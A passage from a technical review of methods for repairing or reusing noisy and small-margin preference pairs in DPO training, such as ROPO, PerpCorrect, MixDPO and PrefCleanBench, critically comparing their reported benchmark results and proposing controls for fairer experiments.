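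The ablation in the 2024 preprint suggests that the new pairs add little. GPT-4 compared answers from Mistral-7B trained on UltraFeedback with answers from an older OpenAI model.

| Version of ROPO | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special loss only | 89.19% | 87.58% | 86.34% |
| With filtering | 89.44% | 88.20% | 88.07% |
| With filtering and new pairs | 91.06% | 88.63% | 87.70% |

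The new pairs raised the win rate by 1.6 points with no added flips and by 0.4 points at a flip rate of 20%, but lowered it by 0.4 points at 40%. *ROPO* describes every component as an improvement, which is not true at 40%. Sampling error on each figure is about one point, so even the largest gain is weak evidence that the new pairs help. The method might be less useful at high flip rates because the model that selects the new pairs was trained on more flipped labels.

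A developer with a reward model can replace both responses in a pair. The usual method is to sample several responses to the prompt, score them, and pair the best with the worst. This works less well as the number of samples grows, because the gap between the highest and lowest scores widens. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the average gap is about 2.3 standard deviations for five responses and about 5 for 100.

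The worst of 100 answers may be garbled or in the wrong language, and learning to avoid it barely helps a model that would almost never write it. The best of 100 is also the answer whose score is most likely to be inflated. If half the variance in the scores comes from the reward model's errors, half of that answer's lead over the average, about 1.25 standard deviations, is also error.

*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) instead selects responses by where they fall in each prompt's score distribution. It estimates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores, then takes the lowest- and highest-scoring responses and those closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. These seven responses can form 21 different pairs, and the study compares the types of pair by training a separate DPO model on each.

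The five middle positions, unlike the minimum and maximum, stay fixed as the number of samples grows. More samples only make it easier to find a response close to the intended score. A rejected response near μ − 2σ, for example, is clearly worse than average but still one the model might write. This fits the argument in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that making the rejected response even worse soon stops helping.

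### Using both responses as targets

When a judge has scored both responses, a developer can also use the scores without changing the responses. *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs* (2024) adds a quality score to the prompt, so the model learns what a response with that score looks like.

Each preference pair can be used for training twice if the prompt specifies a target rating. Suppose the two responses are rated 4 and 2. When the prompt asks for a response rated 4, the first is chosen and the second rejected. When it asks for a response rated 2, these labels are swapped. After training, the developer always asks for the highest rating.

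Relabelling pairs this way handles some doubtful pairs better than plain DPO. If both responses are poor, the model learns that both are low quality rather than that the less bad one is a good answer. If the ratings are equal, the two copies have the same target score but favour opposite responses, so they cancel out and the pair becomes a tie. But the benefit depends on accurate ratings. In the pair about dates, the judge rated the wrong answer 4.5 and the correct one 4.0, so the model would still learn to give the wrong answer when asked for a higher score.

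On AlpacaEval 2, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, models trained this way on UltraFeedback consistently beat both their starting versions and models trained with plain DPO. Plain DPO sometimes made a model worse on Arena-Hard. Average scores on academic tests also improved for most model families. It is less clear that the rejected responses caused these gains, because reward augmentation also gives the model the numerical ratings and creates more training examples.

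### What repair costs

The methods differ most in what a developer must already have.

| Method | Outside information | Main extra work |
|---|---|---|
| PerpCorrect | About 50 verified pairs | Repeated training and scoring with a surrogate |
| Semi-DPO | Several reward models | Scoring every pair, then rounds of labelling and retraining |
| ROPO's new pairs | None | K new responses for each discarded pair |
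| New pairs selected by reward | A reward model | Many new responses per prompt, all scored |
| Reward-augmented data | A score for each response | Up to twice as many training pairs |

Kong and colleagues report that PerpCorrect takes about 24 hours in total, compared with 12 for ordinary training. It needs only a few verified pairs, but their number affects accuracy. On Golden HH with 40% of labels flipped, accuracy was 81.4% with 10 verified pairs, 94.2% with 30 and 95.4% with 50. Increasing the number to 200 added only 0.6 points.

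Qu and colleagues object that clean preference data can be expensive or unavailable. Most developers can afford fifty pairs, but making sure they are clean is harder. The two experts in MultiPref gave different answers on half the items, so verifying each label may take several people and a discussion. Picking only pairs that everyone agrees on would make the set cleaner, but also easier to judge than the data it is supposed to repair.

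Generating responses usually takes much more computation than scoring existing ones, because a model writes one token at a time but can score a whole response in a single pass. Reward-augmented data is the option that requires the least computation when a dataset already has ratings, as UltraFeedback does.

### Replacing people's errors with a model's

Relabelling can reduce the number of wrong labels and still lead to a worse model. Suppose annotators mislabel 20% of pairs at random, so their error rate is the same for every kind of pair. A model then relabels the dataset and gets only 12% wrong, but all its errors fall on the fifth of pairs where the shorter response is better, so it mislabels 60% of those. DPO would then learn to prefer the longer response even where it is worse, which it would not have learned from the original labels.

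*MACPO* (2024) offers some evidence that a labeller's errors carry over to the model trained on its labels. It uses several weaker models as teachers to label data for a stronger one. The stronger model became less helpful and less harmless when random selection replaced a perplexity filter on the teachers' labels.

Using several labellers removes individual quirks but not shared biases. If all five reward models that select Semi-DPO's trusted set favour bright colours, the set will exclude every pair in which people preferred the duller image. The generator then learns from the trusted pairs, where people and reward models agree, and may apply the same bias when it labels the rest.

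PerpCorrect is vulnerable to this in a different way, because its surrogate learns from so few examples. If the better response happens to be longer in 40 of the 50 verified pairs, the surrogate may learn to favour longer responses and swap correct labels throughout the dataset. Kong and colleagues could not have detected this in their experiments, because they flipped labels at random.

A developer can check for such a bias by having people compare the responses again in a random sample of the pairs that the repair relabelled, without showing them the old or new label. If the new labels mostly favour longer responses and people often agree with the original annotators, the repair has probably added its own bias.

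## Training on small-margin pairs with supervised fine-tuning

Relabelling can't repair a pair whose responses are equally good, because neither label would be right, but the responses may still be worth learning from. Pang and colleagues claim that pairs which harm a model under DPO can help it under SFT, where the model only imitates the chosen response. That response then only has to be good, not better than the rejected one. PLC-DPO's tie loss instead pulls the margin of an equally good pair towards zero, which prevents a false preference but teaches the model nothing from either response.

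### How MixDPO works

Pang and colleagues proposed using SFT on small-margin pairs after testing DPO on three groups of pairs, sorted by rating gap. DPO worked less well as the gap narrowed. On the hardest group, with the smallest gap, the training loss also fell more slowly and the DPO margins stayed smaller. They concluded that DPO suits the easier pairs and that SFT should be used for the rest.

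Their method, MixDPO, sorts the dataset by rating gap and trains on the pairs with the largest gaps first. Pairs with a gap of at least τ get the DPO loss, and pairs below τ get the SFT loss. If z is 1 for a pair below τ and 0 for any other pair, the combined loss is

(1 − z) · L(m) − z · (1/T) · log π_θ(chosen|x),

where L(m) is the ordinary DPO loss and T is the number of tokens in the chosen response. The second term ignores the rejected response and directly raises the probability of the chosen one, so it avoids likelihood displacement.

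The default τ = 0.5 sends 7,387 of about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs to SFT. With 128 pairs per update, training consists of about 420 DPO updates followed by 58 SFT updates. Sorting by rating gap takes almost no computation, whereas calculating CHES scores for 60,000 pairs took 50 minutes on eight H100 processors, longer than the 40 minutes needed for training.

Most of the 7,387 pairs are probably exact ties. The ratings in the paper's examples are all whole or half points on a scale up to 10, and Pang and colleagues describe 0.5 as the minimum margin. If all the ratings are whole or half points, any margin below 0.5 must be zero. All five small-margin pairs they print have equal ratings. In one, the user asks how the model has been, and both replies get 7. In another, the responses differ by a single word, and both get 8. In pairs like these, it makes little difference which response the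 model imitates.

### MixDPO against ordinary DPO

The main experiments used Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before DPO | 3.73% | 10.19% | 3.9% | 4.82 |
| Llama, DPO | 9.37% | 16.77% | 20.4% | 5.94 |
| Llama, Selective DPO | 8.85% | 30.43% | 20.5% | 5.82 |
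| Llama, MixDPO | 14.42% | 36.65% | 16.6% | 6.17 |
| Mistral, before DPO | 2.39% | 1.24% | 3.0% | 4.53 |
| Mistral, DPO | 5.14% | 4.72% | 10.0% | 5.14 |
| Mistral, Selective DPO | 3.91% | 5.47% | 10.2% | 4.98 |
| Mistral, MixDPO | 7.67% | 6.71% | 10.2% | 5.55 |

With Llama, MixDPO beat DPO by five points in length-controlled win rate and by 0.23 on MT-Bench, but scored 3.8 points lower on Arena-Hard. Six of the nine other methods in the full comparison beat MixDPO on Arena-Hard. The paper's claim that MixDPO consistently outperforms the baselines on all three benchmarks is therefore wrong for Llama. With Mistral, MixDPO beat DPO on every measure, though by only 0.2 points on Arena-Hard. Counting ties as half a win increases that lead to 5.5 points, but also increases MixDPO's deficit with Llama to 4.9 points.

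The comparison with DPO is not entirely fair. Pang and colleagues trained MixDPO themselves and chose the learning rate that worked best for it, but they used DPO models that another team had released.

MixDPO's raw win rate with Llama also needs checking. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so if the judge picks a winner each time, a win rate of p has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/804). Fourteen of the 16 standard errors in the paper's appendix fit this formula. The two exceptions are MixDPO and Selective DPO, both with Llama. MixDPO's reported standard error is 0.92 points, but its win rate of 36.65% should give 1.70. A standard error of 0.92 would fit a win rate of about 7%. Both mismatches may be copying errors, but they affect the two highest raw win rates in the comparison.

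MixDPO also had higher length-controlled win rates than DPO in three further tests:

- With Qwen-2.5-7B, it scored 3.45%, compared with 2.38% for DPO and 3.12% for Selective DPO. These differences are small enough to be sampling error.
- With Llama-3-8B and Argilla's 7,000 pairs, it scored 9.23%. DPO scored 2.90%, below the starting model's 3.73%.
- With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it scored 29.47% using ratings from GPT-4o-mini and 29.02% using the dataset's reward-model scores. DPO scored 19.53%.

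In the last test, Selective DPO scored only 3.25%. Leaving out half the data is unlikely to lower the score that much, so something probably went wrong in that run.

MixDPO's average score over six academic tests was higher than DPO's, by 0.7 points with Llama and 2.2 with Mistral. DPO lowered Mistral's score on the GSM8K maths problems from 38.5 to 30.5, but MixDPO left it at 38.5.

### Discarding, comparing or imitating

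To isolate the effect of the SFT stage, Pang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on the same sorted pairs with DPO, then compared discarding the small-margin pairs, continuing with DPO on them, and switching to SFT. SFT gave a notably higher length-controlled win rate than discarding the pairs, without much loss in raw win rate. Sorting the data alone also helped. Replacing DPO with the related IPO loss gave a similar improvement.

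This is better evidence for the SFT stage than the main results, because all three versions share the same first stage. If imitation raises the length-controlled win rate but not the raw one, the model may mainly be learning to write shorter answers. Pang and colleagues say that the SFT stage counteracts DPO's tendency to produce overly long responses. The loss could contribute to this, because dividing by T gives each token in a 50-token response four times as much weight as a token in a 200-token one.

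*ComPO* (2025) uses a similar design to test another way of using noisy pairs. It splits UltraFeedback into clean and noisy pairs by margin, then compares a model trained with DPO on all the pairs, a model trained with DPO on only the clean pairs, and the clean-pair model after further training on 100 noisy pairs with a different method. Comparing the clean-pair model before and after this further training makes it easier to see what the noisy pairs and the new method add together.

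In another experiment, DPO on ties made one model worse and improved another. Pang and colleagues selected 2,000 pairs in which both responses had the same high rating and 2,000 in which both had the same low rating. Llama's length-controlled win rate fell from 3.73% to 2.68% after DPO on the high-rated ties and to 2.88% after DPO on the low-rated ones. Mistral's rose from 2.39% to 4.20% and 3.27%, respectively. The absolute quality of the tied responses therefore had no consistent effect under DPO.

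The threshold matters a great deal. The table shows what happened when MixDPO sent more of UltraFeedback to SFT.

| τ | Pairs sent to SFT | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7,387 | 14.42% | 36.65% |
| 1.0 | 18,653 | 6.48% | 25.47% |
| 1.5 | 30,653 | 3.80% | 2.61% |

At τ = 1.0, MixDPO had a lower length-controlled win rate than ordinary DPO. At τ = 1.5, that rate fell back to about the starting model's level, and the raw win rate was far below the starting model's. The smaller DPO stage is unlikely to explain the drop, because Selective DPO also applies DPO to only half the pairs and scored 8.85%. The longer SFT stage of about 240 updates probably undid much of what the model had learned from DPO.

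The advantage also disappeared when Pang and colleagues changed the difficulty score. Sorting UltraFeedback by reward-model margin instead of rating gap gave a length-controlled win rate of 7.05%, and sorting by how different the two responses were in content gave 8.75%. But both runs used a learning rate ten times lower than the main experiment's, so the change of score may not be the cause.

### Would other chosen responses do as well?

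A short SFT stage after DPO might help regardless of which pairs the responses came from, so MixDPO's results do not show that small-margin pairs are especially useful for SFT. The paper and its appendix do not include a control that fine-tunes the same DPO model on an equal number of chosen responses from easy or random pairs.

The appendix includes a test of SFT alone, without DPO, on the chosen responses from the whole dataset. Llama's length-controlled win rate fell from 3.73% to 0.27%, while Mistral's rose slightly, from 2.39% to 2.86%. Adding the rejected responses made both models a little worse. A full run of SFT was very harmful for Llama, but a short one after DPO seems to have helped. This fits the idea that the amount of SFT matters, but is little evidence about which responses are best to train on.

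In a robustness test that comes closer to the missing control, Pang and colleagues swapped the hardest tenth of the pairs with the next-hardest tenth, so that the hardest pairs went to DPO and the slightly easier ones to SFT. The length-controlled win rate fell from 14.42% to 8.72%, below that of ordinary DPO. The drop could mean that the chosen responses in the hardest pairs are better SFT targets, or that those pairs did harm when they were added to the DPO stage. The test can't separate these two explanations.

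A proper test would set aside equal numbers of tied, random and easy pairs, then run DPO once on the rest. Three copies of the resulting model would each get the same amount of SFT on the chosen responses from one of the three sets. The pairs must be set aside before DPO because otherwise the model would already have seen the easy responses. A fourth copy could be trained on the rejected responses from the tied pairs. If those pairs really are ties, this copy should do about as well as the one trained on their chosen responses, and a developer could use both responses.

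Avoiding likelihood displacement does not convincingly explain MixDPO's gains either. Pang and colleagues tested several other remedies for displacement on the same model and dataset, and all had lower length-controlled win rates than ordinary DPO's 9.37%. Removing the pairs with the highest CHES scores gave 8.13% when 90% of the data remained and 6.16% when half remained. Adding an SFT term to the DPO loss on every pair gave 4.25%.

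They also found that responses with similar ratings tended to be less alike in content than responses with different ratings, which they attribute to the limits of the model that measured similarity. If the finding is right, though, small-gap pairs are not usually the near-identical responses that the displacement argument assumes.

The SFT term has given better results elsewhere. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on UltraFeedback and tested them on IFEval, which checks whether answers follow precise instructions. Adding the term raised the average score from 25.25 to 25.95 for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and from 72.73 to 73.53 for the 7-billion one. These gains are small, but they suggest that the term's effect depends on the training settings and the benchmark.

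### Why the chosen response matters so much

There is a good theoretical reason to expect little from ties under DPO. Let π_w(y|x) be the share of chosen responses to a prompt that are y, and π_l(y|x) the share of rejected responses that are y. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* proves that if the chosen and rejected responses are independent of each other, the model with the lowest DPO loss is proportional to

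π_ref(y|x) · [π_w(y|x)/π_l(y|x)]^(1/β).

Suppose a response makes up 30% of the chosen responses and 10% of the rejected ones. With β = 1, DPO triples its probability relative to a response that is equally common in both groups. When the labels on ties are arbitrary, every response is equally likely to be chosen or rejected, so the ratio of the two shares is 1 and the ideal model is the reference model. In a finite dataset, DPO can then learn only chance imbalances between the two groups.

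In one special case, DPO almost becomes SFT. Suppose good chosen responses stay fixed while the model being trained writes the rejected ones. A model's probabilities always add up to one, so pushing down its own samples, each with equal weight, has no effect on average:

Σ π_θ(y|x) · ∇ log π_θ(y|x) = ∇ Σ π_θ(y|x) = 0.

Early in training, the factor σ(−m) is close to ½ for every pair, so the weights are nearly equal. This leaves imitation of the chosen responses and a penalty for drifting from the reference model.

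*What Matters in Data for DPO?* tested this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model already trained with SFT. A reward model picked the best available response to each UltraFeedback prompt. The table compares SFT on these responses with DPO that uses them as the chosen responses, with either the model's own responses or the worst available ones as the rejected responses. MMLU is a broad test of knowledge.

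| Training | Length-controlled win rate | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7% | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 |
| SFT on the best responses | 35.8% | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 |
| DPO, best against the model's own | 37.6% | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 |
| DPO, best against worst | 36.5% | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 |

Imitation alone produced nearly all of DPO's gain in win rate. On the other three tests, DPO comparing the best responses with the worst scored three to five points higher than imitation, so the rejected responses did help there. On a second dataset, Open Assistant 2, imitation raised the win rate to 18.7% and DPO against the worst responses raised it to 20.9%.

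These results look very different from the 0.27% that Llama scored after full SFT in Pang and colleagues' experiment. The better results used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and responses selected from a larger pool. Pang and colleagues used a standard SFT recipe, and SFT usually has a much higher learning rate than DPO. Their starting model, for example, had been trained at a rate 20 times higher. A fair test of imitation should therefore tune the learning rate for SFT separately.

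*What Matters in Data for DPO?* varied both the quality of the chosen response and the size of the gap under DPO, and quality again mattered more. With small gaps, averaging 1.3 to 1.5 points on the reward model's scale, the length-controlled win rate was 28.4% when the chosen responses were good and 21.3% when they were poor. Pairs with large gaps but poor chosen responses gave 24.3%. Keeping the good chosen responses and replacing only the rejected ones widened the average gap from 1.34 to 4.51, but raised the win rate only from 28.4% to 29.2%.

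Ordinary DPO on the small-gap pairs with good chosen responses more than doubled the starting model's 12.7% win rate. This supports learning from the chosen responses in small-margin pairs, but it weakens the claim that the pairs need SFT. Most of those pairs were probably not exact ties, so their labels still contained information. This may also help explain MixDPO's sensitivity to the threshold τ. Raising τ from 0.5 to 1.0 would move pairs with a half-point gap from DPO to SFT, which doesn't teach the model which response was better.

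This study used a reward model to define quality throughout. If the reward model and the benchmark judge both give higher scores to the same style, the study will overstate how much the chosen response matters for anything other than style.

### When imitation does harm

SFT trains the model to imitate the chosen response even when that response is bad. In a reversed pair, the model imitates the worse response, which does little harm if the two are nearly equal in quality, but more if the judge has misrated one of them. The pair about dates has a rating gap of 0.5 in favour of the wrong answer, so it would go to the DPO stage at the default threshold and to the SFT stage at τ = 1.0. Either stage would train the model towards the wrong answer, but only DPO would directly lower the probability of the correct one.

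Pairs with two poor responses are a bigger problem. If both responses invent web links, DPO teaches the model to prefer one over the other, while SFT teaches it to invent links. MixDPO doesn't guard against this because a pair rated 2 and 2 has the same rating gap as a pair rated 8 and 8. The test of high- and low-rated ties used only DPO, so it doesn't show how harmful low-rated ties would be under SFT.

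Poor chosen responses can be harmful even under DPO. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, training on low-quality chosen responses from Open Assistant 2, paired with even worse ones, lowered the IFEval score from 74.3 to 66.5. MixDPO could guard against this by applying supervised fine-tuning only to chosen responses whose own ratings are high enough, but Pang and colleagues did not try this.

Safety data gives reasons both for and against using SFT on small-margin pairs. When Razin and colleagues trained models with DPO on pairs of refusals, the models refused less often. Imitating either refusal should make them refuse more often, so such pairs are good candidates for SFT. But in many of Dolci's unsafe pairs, the chosen response complies with a harmful request, and SFT would teach the model to do the same.

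Imitation also helps little if the model being trained wrote both responses. When the two are tied, the label is arbitrary, so the chosen response is effectively a random sample from the model. The identity above implies that imitating such samples has no effect on average at the start of training. A developer could still gain from these pairs by imitating only the highly rated responses, but the benefit would then come from the ratings rather than the original preference labels.

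## How far the benchmark results can be compared

Most of the results so far come from the developers of the method being tested. They chose the dataset, the judge and the settings, and often took their baselines from someone else's paper. Broader comparisons are rarer, and they cast doubt on some of the published gains.

### Removing or flipping suspect pairs

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 methods of cleaning preference data in a common set-up called PrefCleanBench. Ten of the methods come from five ways of finding suspect pairs, each with one version that removes the pairs and one that flips their labels:

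- GPT-4o scores both responses, and a pair is suspect if the rejected response scores higher.
- Eight reward models, trained on the dataset itself, score each pair, and the pairs with the lowest average margins are suspect.
- Six public reward models vote, and a pair is suspect if all six favour the rejected response.
- The same six models vote, but a majority is enough.
- Llama-3-8B measures how much the prompt helps it predict each response, and a cutoff on the difference between the two responses marks the suspect pairs.

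The other three methods only remove data. Two keep 6,000 prompts, selected for complexity or variety, and the third filters data by how well the prompt predicts the chosen response.

The main experiments used Llama-3-8B and four datasets: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2. GPT-4o compared each model's answers to 200 prompts with those of a model trained on the original data. A separate reward model also scored the answers.

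Removing detected pairs usually did better than flipping them. Across 20 direct comparisons, covering five detection methods on four datasets, removal had the higher GPT-4o score in 14 and the higher average reward in 16. Removing the pairs that a majority voted against gave the highest average reward on every dataset. On PKU-SafeRLHF, it raised the average reward from 6.32 to 8.48, while flipping the same pairs lowered it to 3.18.

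Yeh and Li read 50 of the pairs that the majority vote flagged in HelpSteer2. Many had prompts too flawed for any label to make the pair useful, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without any product data. Some had correct labels, which flipping made wrong. Wrong flips were also more harmful than they would be under DPO alone, because each model first went through SFT on the chosen responses in its own version of the dataset. After a wrong flip, the model was trained to imitate the worse response during SFT and then to prefer it during DPO.

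Yeh and Li's explanation for why voting beat a single judge is less convincing. They argue that when both responses are harmful, a single judge keeps about half the pairs, while a committee splits its votes and removes more. But removal takes at least four of the six votes. If each model voted at random, that would happen 34% of the time, so the committee would remove fewer of these pairs than the single judge. The voting method also comes from an earlier paper by the same research group, so this was not an independent test of it.

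It is less certain that cleaning helped at all on UltraFeedback. All 13 methods scored at least 58% against the uncleaned data when GPT-4o judged them, but this measure counts a tie as a success, so two equally good models that tied on a fifth of the prompts would each score 60%. Ten of the 13 methods had a lower average reward than no cleaning, and all 13 scored lower than no cleaning under a second reward model. Removing data by majority vote raised the average reward for all five base models on both HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, but in only five of ten cases on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2 combined.

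PrefCleanBench has no random subset as a control. Keeping only 6,000 complex prompts gave the best GPT-4o score on HH-RLHF, 76%, but it also cut DPO training from about 2,500 updates to fewer than 100, so a random 6,000 prompts might have scored as well.

One result suggests that single training runs vary a great deal. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing only the pairs that all six models voted against lowered the average reward to 3.27. The majority vote removes those pairs and others, yet it gave the best result.

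### Random selection in online DPO

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) used random selection as their main baseline. They studied online DPO, in which the current model generates several responses to each prompt in a batch at every step. A selector picks pairs of these responses, a judge labels the pairs, and DPO updates the model.

Their selector has two stages. It first estimates the model's uncertainty about each prompt from the M responses it has written:

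H(x) ≈ −(1/M) · Σ log π_θ(y_i|x).

The method keeps the prompts where the model is most unsure what to write. From these, it picks the pairs with the largest absolute DPO margin, |m|, where the model most strongly prefers one response. The alternative was to draw the same number of pairs at random.

The team trained four models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on prompts from HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. The judges ranged from DeBERTa, a small and weak reward model, to GPT-5. Selection brought little consistent gain in win rate against the starting model. With Qwen3-1.7B, it had no significant advantage under any judge, and it did worse than random choice when GPT-5-mini was the judge. Selection also made each training cycle about 20 times as long.

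Selection did help one model, Gemma-2B, when it was trained for harmlessness on DeBERTa's labels. Random choice lowered its average accuracy on general benchmarks by 12.4 points, with a standard deviation of 14.1, because some runs collapsed, while the selector lowered it by only 0.4 points. A high win rate did not rule out such losses. Some models trained on DeBERTa's labels won more than 90% of comparisons judged by DeBERTa, even though their accuracy fell by over ten points.

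These results are weak evidence about filtering a fixed dataset. In online DPO, all the responses come from the current model and nobody has labelled them yet, so a filter has no reversed labels to find. A fixed dataset contains labelling errors and responses from many models, so filtering can make more difference. In Deng and colleagues' main experiments, selected pairs beat random ones by 5 to 10 points. Oh and colleagues also tested only one selector. However, their two checks, a random baseline and a separate test of general ability, are just as necessary with fixed data.

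### One method, several scores

The table shows how much a single method's score can change between papers, or between settings within a paper. The first three rows give length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the last two give win rates against DPO trained on the same data.

| Method | Higher score | Lower score |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, Llama-3-8B | Gao, Li and colleagues: 18.2% | Pang and colleagues: 9.37% |
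| Selective DPO, Llama-3-8B | Gao, Li and colleagues: 24.9% | Pang and colleagues: 8.85% |
| Selective DPO, both from Pang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B: 8.85% | Llama-3-8B-Instruct: 3.25% |
| Dr. DPO, 30% of labels flipped | Qu and colleagues, TL;DR: 75.9% | Cho and colleagues, Nectar-60k: 54.3% |
| ROPO, no added flips, both from Cho and colleagues | UltraFeedback: 59.6% | All 57 combinations: 46.7% |

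The first row is the most informative because the model was probably the same in both papers. Both teams took their DPO baseline from SimPO's developers (SimPO is a variant of DPO that needs no reference model). Gao, Li and colleagues copied the published score, while Pang and colleagues downloaded the released model, generated new answers and had GPT-4.1 judge them. The new score was half the published one. For Mistral-7B, it was two-thirds lower, at 5.14% instead of 15.1%.

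Selective DPO fell further than DPO did, going from 6.7 points ahead to half a point behind, so the judge may not be the only cause. Pang and colleagues trained their own version of Selective DPO, using the difficulty scores its developers had released. The 3.25% for the instruction-tuned model cannot be compared with the developers' 24.9%, which is for a model fine-tuned from the base version of Llama.

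The 75.9% win rate for Dr. DPO is calculated from Qu and colleagues' wins minus losses, counting each tie as half a win. The two teams used the same flip rate and the same kind of opponent, but different models, datasets and judges.

ROPO's overall average depends on the mix of datasets. Of the 57 combinations, 21 use UltraFeedback and only seven use ORPO-mix-40k. The method that Cho and colleagues call rDPO came second overall because it did well on HH-Golden. Without HH-Golden, its average would fall from 55.5% to 47.1%, below ROPO's 49.5%.

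### Why the scores change

Adjusting for length can reverse a ranking even when the judge and the answers stay the same. After training on Argilla's 7,000 pairs, Llama-3-8B had a raw win rate of 12.17% with DPO and 5.84% with SimPO. After the adjustment, the win rates were 2.90% with DPO and 7.07% with SimPO. The two papers may therefore disagree about which method is better only because one adjusts for length and the other does not.

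A win rate also depends on the opponent. AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 Turbo, Oh and colleagues used the starting model, and Cho and colleagues used a model trained with DPO. With Llama-3-8B, MixDPO had a win rate of 14.42% against GPT-4 Turbo, and DPO had 9.37%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, MixDPO would then win about 62% of direct comparisons with DPO. A five-point gain in one paper can therefore be equivalent to a win rate 12 points above 50% in another.

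The label-flipping experiments by Cho and colleagues measure win rates against two different DPO baselines. Against DPO trained on the original labels, Dr. DPO's win rate fell from 51.25% to 33.75% as the flip rate rose from 5% to 30%. Against DPO trained on the same flipped labels, its win rate rose from 46.2% with no flips to 54.3% at a 30% flip rate. The second baseline gets worse as the flip rate rises, so a method can gain on it without improving. The two tests also used different models and datasets.

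Developers usually tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. Gao, Li and colleagues decided to keep half of UltraFeedback after looking at win rates on AlpacaEval 2's prompts, although a reward model judged the responses. Cho and colleagues retrained PLC-DPO with 24 different settings, and its average win rate ranged from 52.9% to 64.4%. They don't report doing this for the other methods, some of which might have gained as much.

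Changing the random seed can affect results more than changing the method. Cho and colleagues trained plain DPO with three seeds and compared each model with the one from the first seed. On Vicuna's 80 prompts, the average win rate was 41.3%. If that average includes the first model's comparison with itself, counted as 50%, the other two models averaged about 37%. On AlpacaEval 2 they averaged about 46%. A gain of three or four points from a single run could therefore be due to the seed alone.

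Win rates can also make small differences in quality look large. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded AlpacaEval 2 answers one at a time on a ten-point scale, DPO averaged 5.59 and PLC-DPO 5.80. In direct comparisons with DPO, PLC-DPO had a win rate of 56.75%.

### Random flips and natural errors

In most experiments on label noise, researchers swap labels at random so that they know which ones are wrong. These random errors are easier to detect than the ones people make. Suppose half the pairs in a dataset are clear, with a true reward margin of 3, and half are close, with a margin of 0.3. Random flips fall equally on both halves. Annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry model would pick the worse response in 5% of the clear pairs and 43% of the close ones, so 90% of their errors would be in the close pairs, where a wrong label is hardest to detect.

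PLC-DPO's results fit this argument. At a 20% flip rate, its flip weight ranked flipped pairs above untouched ones 73% of the time in the better of the two experiments described earlier. When Cho and colleagues flipped hard pairs, the figure was 49%, no better than guessing.

Success with randomly flipped labels may not carry over to natural errors. rDPO beat plain DPO in most of the random-flip tests described earlier. But when Yeh and Li trained Llama-3-8B with both losses on the original labels of their four datasets, rDPO had the lower average reward on all four. On HH-RLHF, rDPO scored 4.24 and DPO 6.00. Better settings might have helped rDPO, since they used the same learning rate for all the losses.

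Random flips may still be a reasonable way to measure the damage noise does. Im and Li found that errors concentrated on close pairs lowered ranking accuracy in much the same way as uniform flips. But a method that finds random flips may not find natural errors.

Only two of these studies trained on real disagreement between annotators. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* and Cao and colleagues' test of RE-PO with separate annotators both used MultiPref for this. Cho and colleagues used MultiPref only to examine a model they had already trained. The datasets in PrefCleanBench contain natural errors, but nobody knows which labels they affect. Yeh and Li therefore could not measure how many of the pairs they removed were mislabelled, and they suggest building a benchmark with partly verified labels.

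### Controls for a reuse experiment

A test of whether set-aside pairs are worth reusing should start from one dataset, divided into kept and set-aside pairs. None of the experiments described so far has all of these controls:

- **Equal training steps.** Every model gets the same number of updates, so a model trained only on the kept pairs sees some of them more than once. This rules out the length of training as an explanation.
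- **A random subset of equal size.** One model trains on as many randomly chosen pairs as the filter kept, as in Deng and colleagues' experiments.
- **The set-aside pairs under each loss.** All the models train on the kept pairs with ordinary DPO. Separate copies also train on the set-aside pairs with DPO, with a noise-resistant loss, with the labels reversed, or with SFT on the chosen responses. An equal number of random pairs gets the same treatments, a comparison missing from the MixDPO experiments.
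- **Several seeds.** In the three-seed test, plain DPO's score on AlpacaEval 2 had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With that much variation, the difference between two three-seed averages has a standard error of 2.2 points, so a gain of less than about four points is inconclusive. Ten seeds would reduce the standard error to 1.2.
- **A second judge.** It should come from a different developer than the model that scored or labelled the pairs, and its verdicts need an adjustment for length. Tests of general accuracy should accompany it.

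Each version also needs its own learning-rate search, with the same number of trials and on prompts that are not in the final test.

A university laboratory could run an experiment like this. Cho and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback in about eight hours on two RTX A6000 graphics cards, updating only a small set of added parameters. At that rate, training seven versions with ten seeds each would take about 23 days on the same hardware, not counting the tuning.
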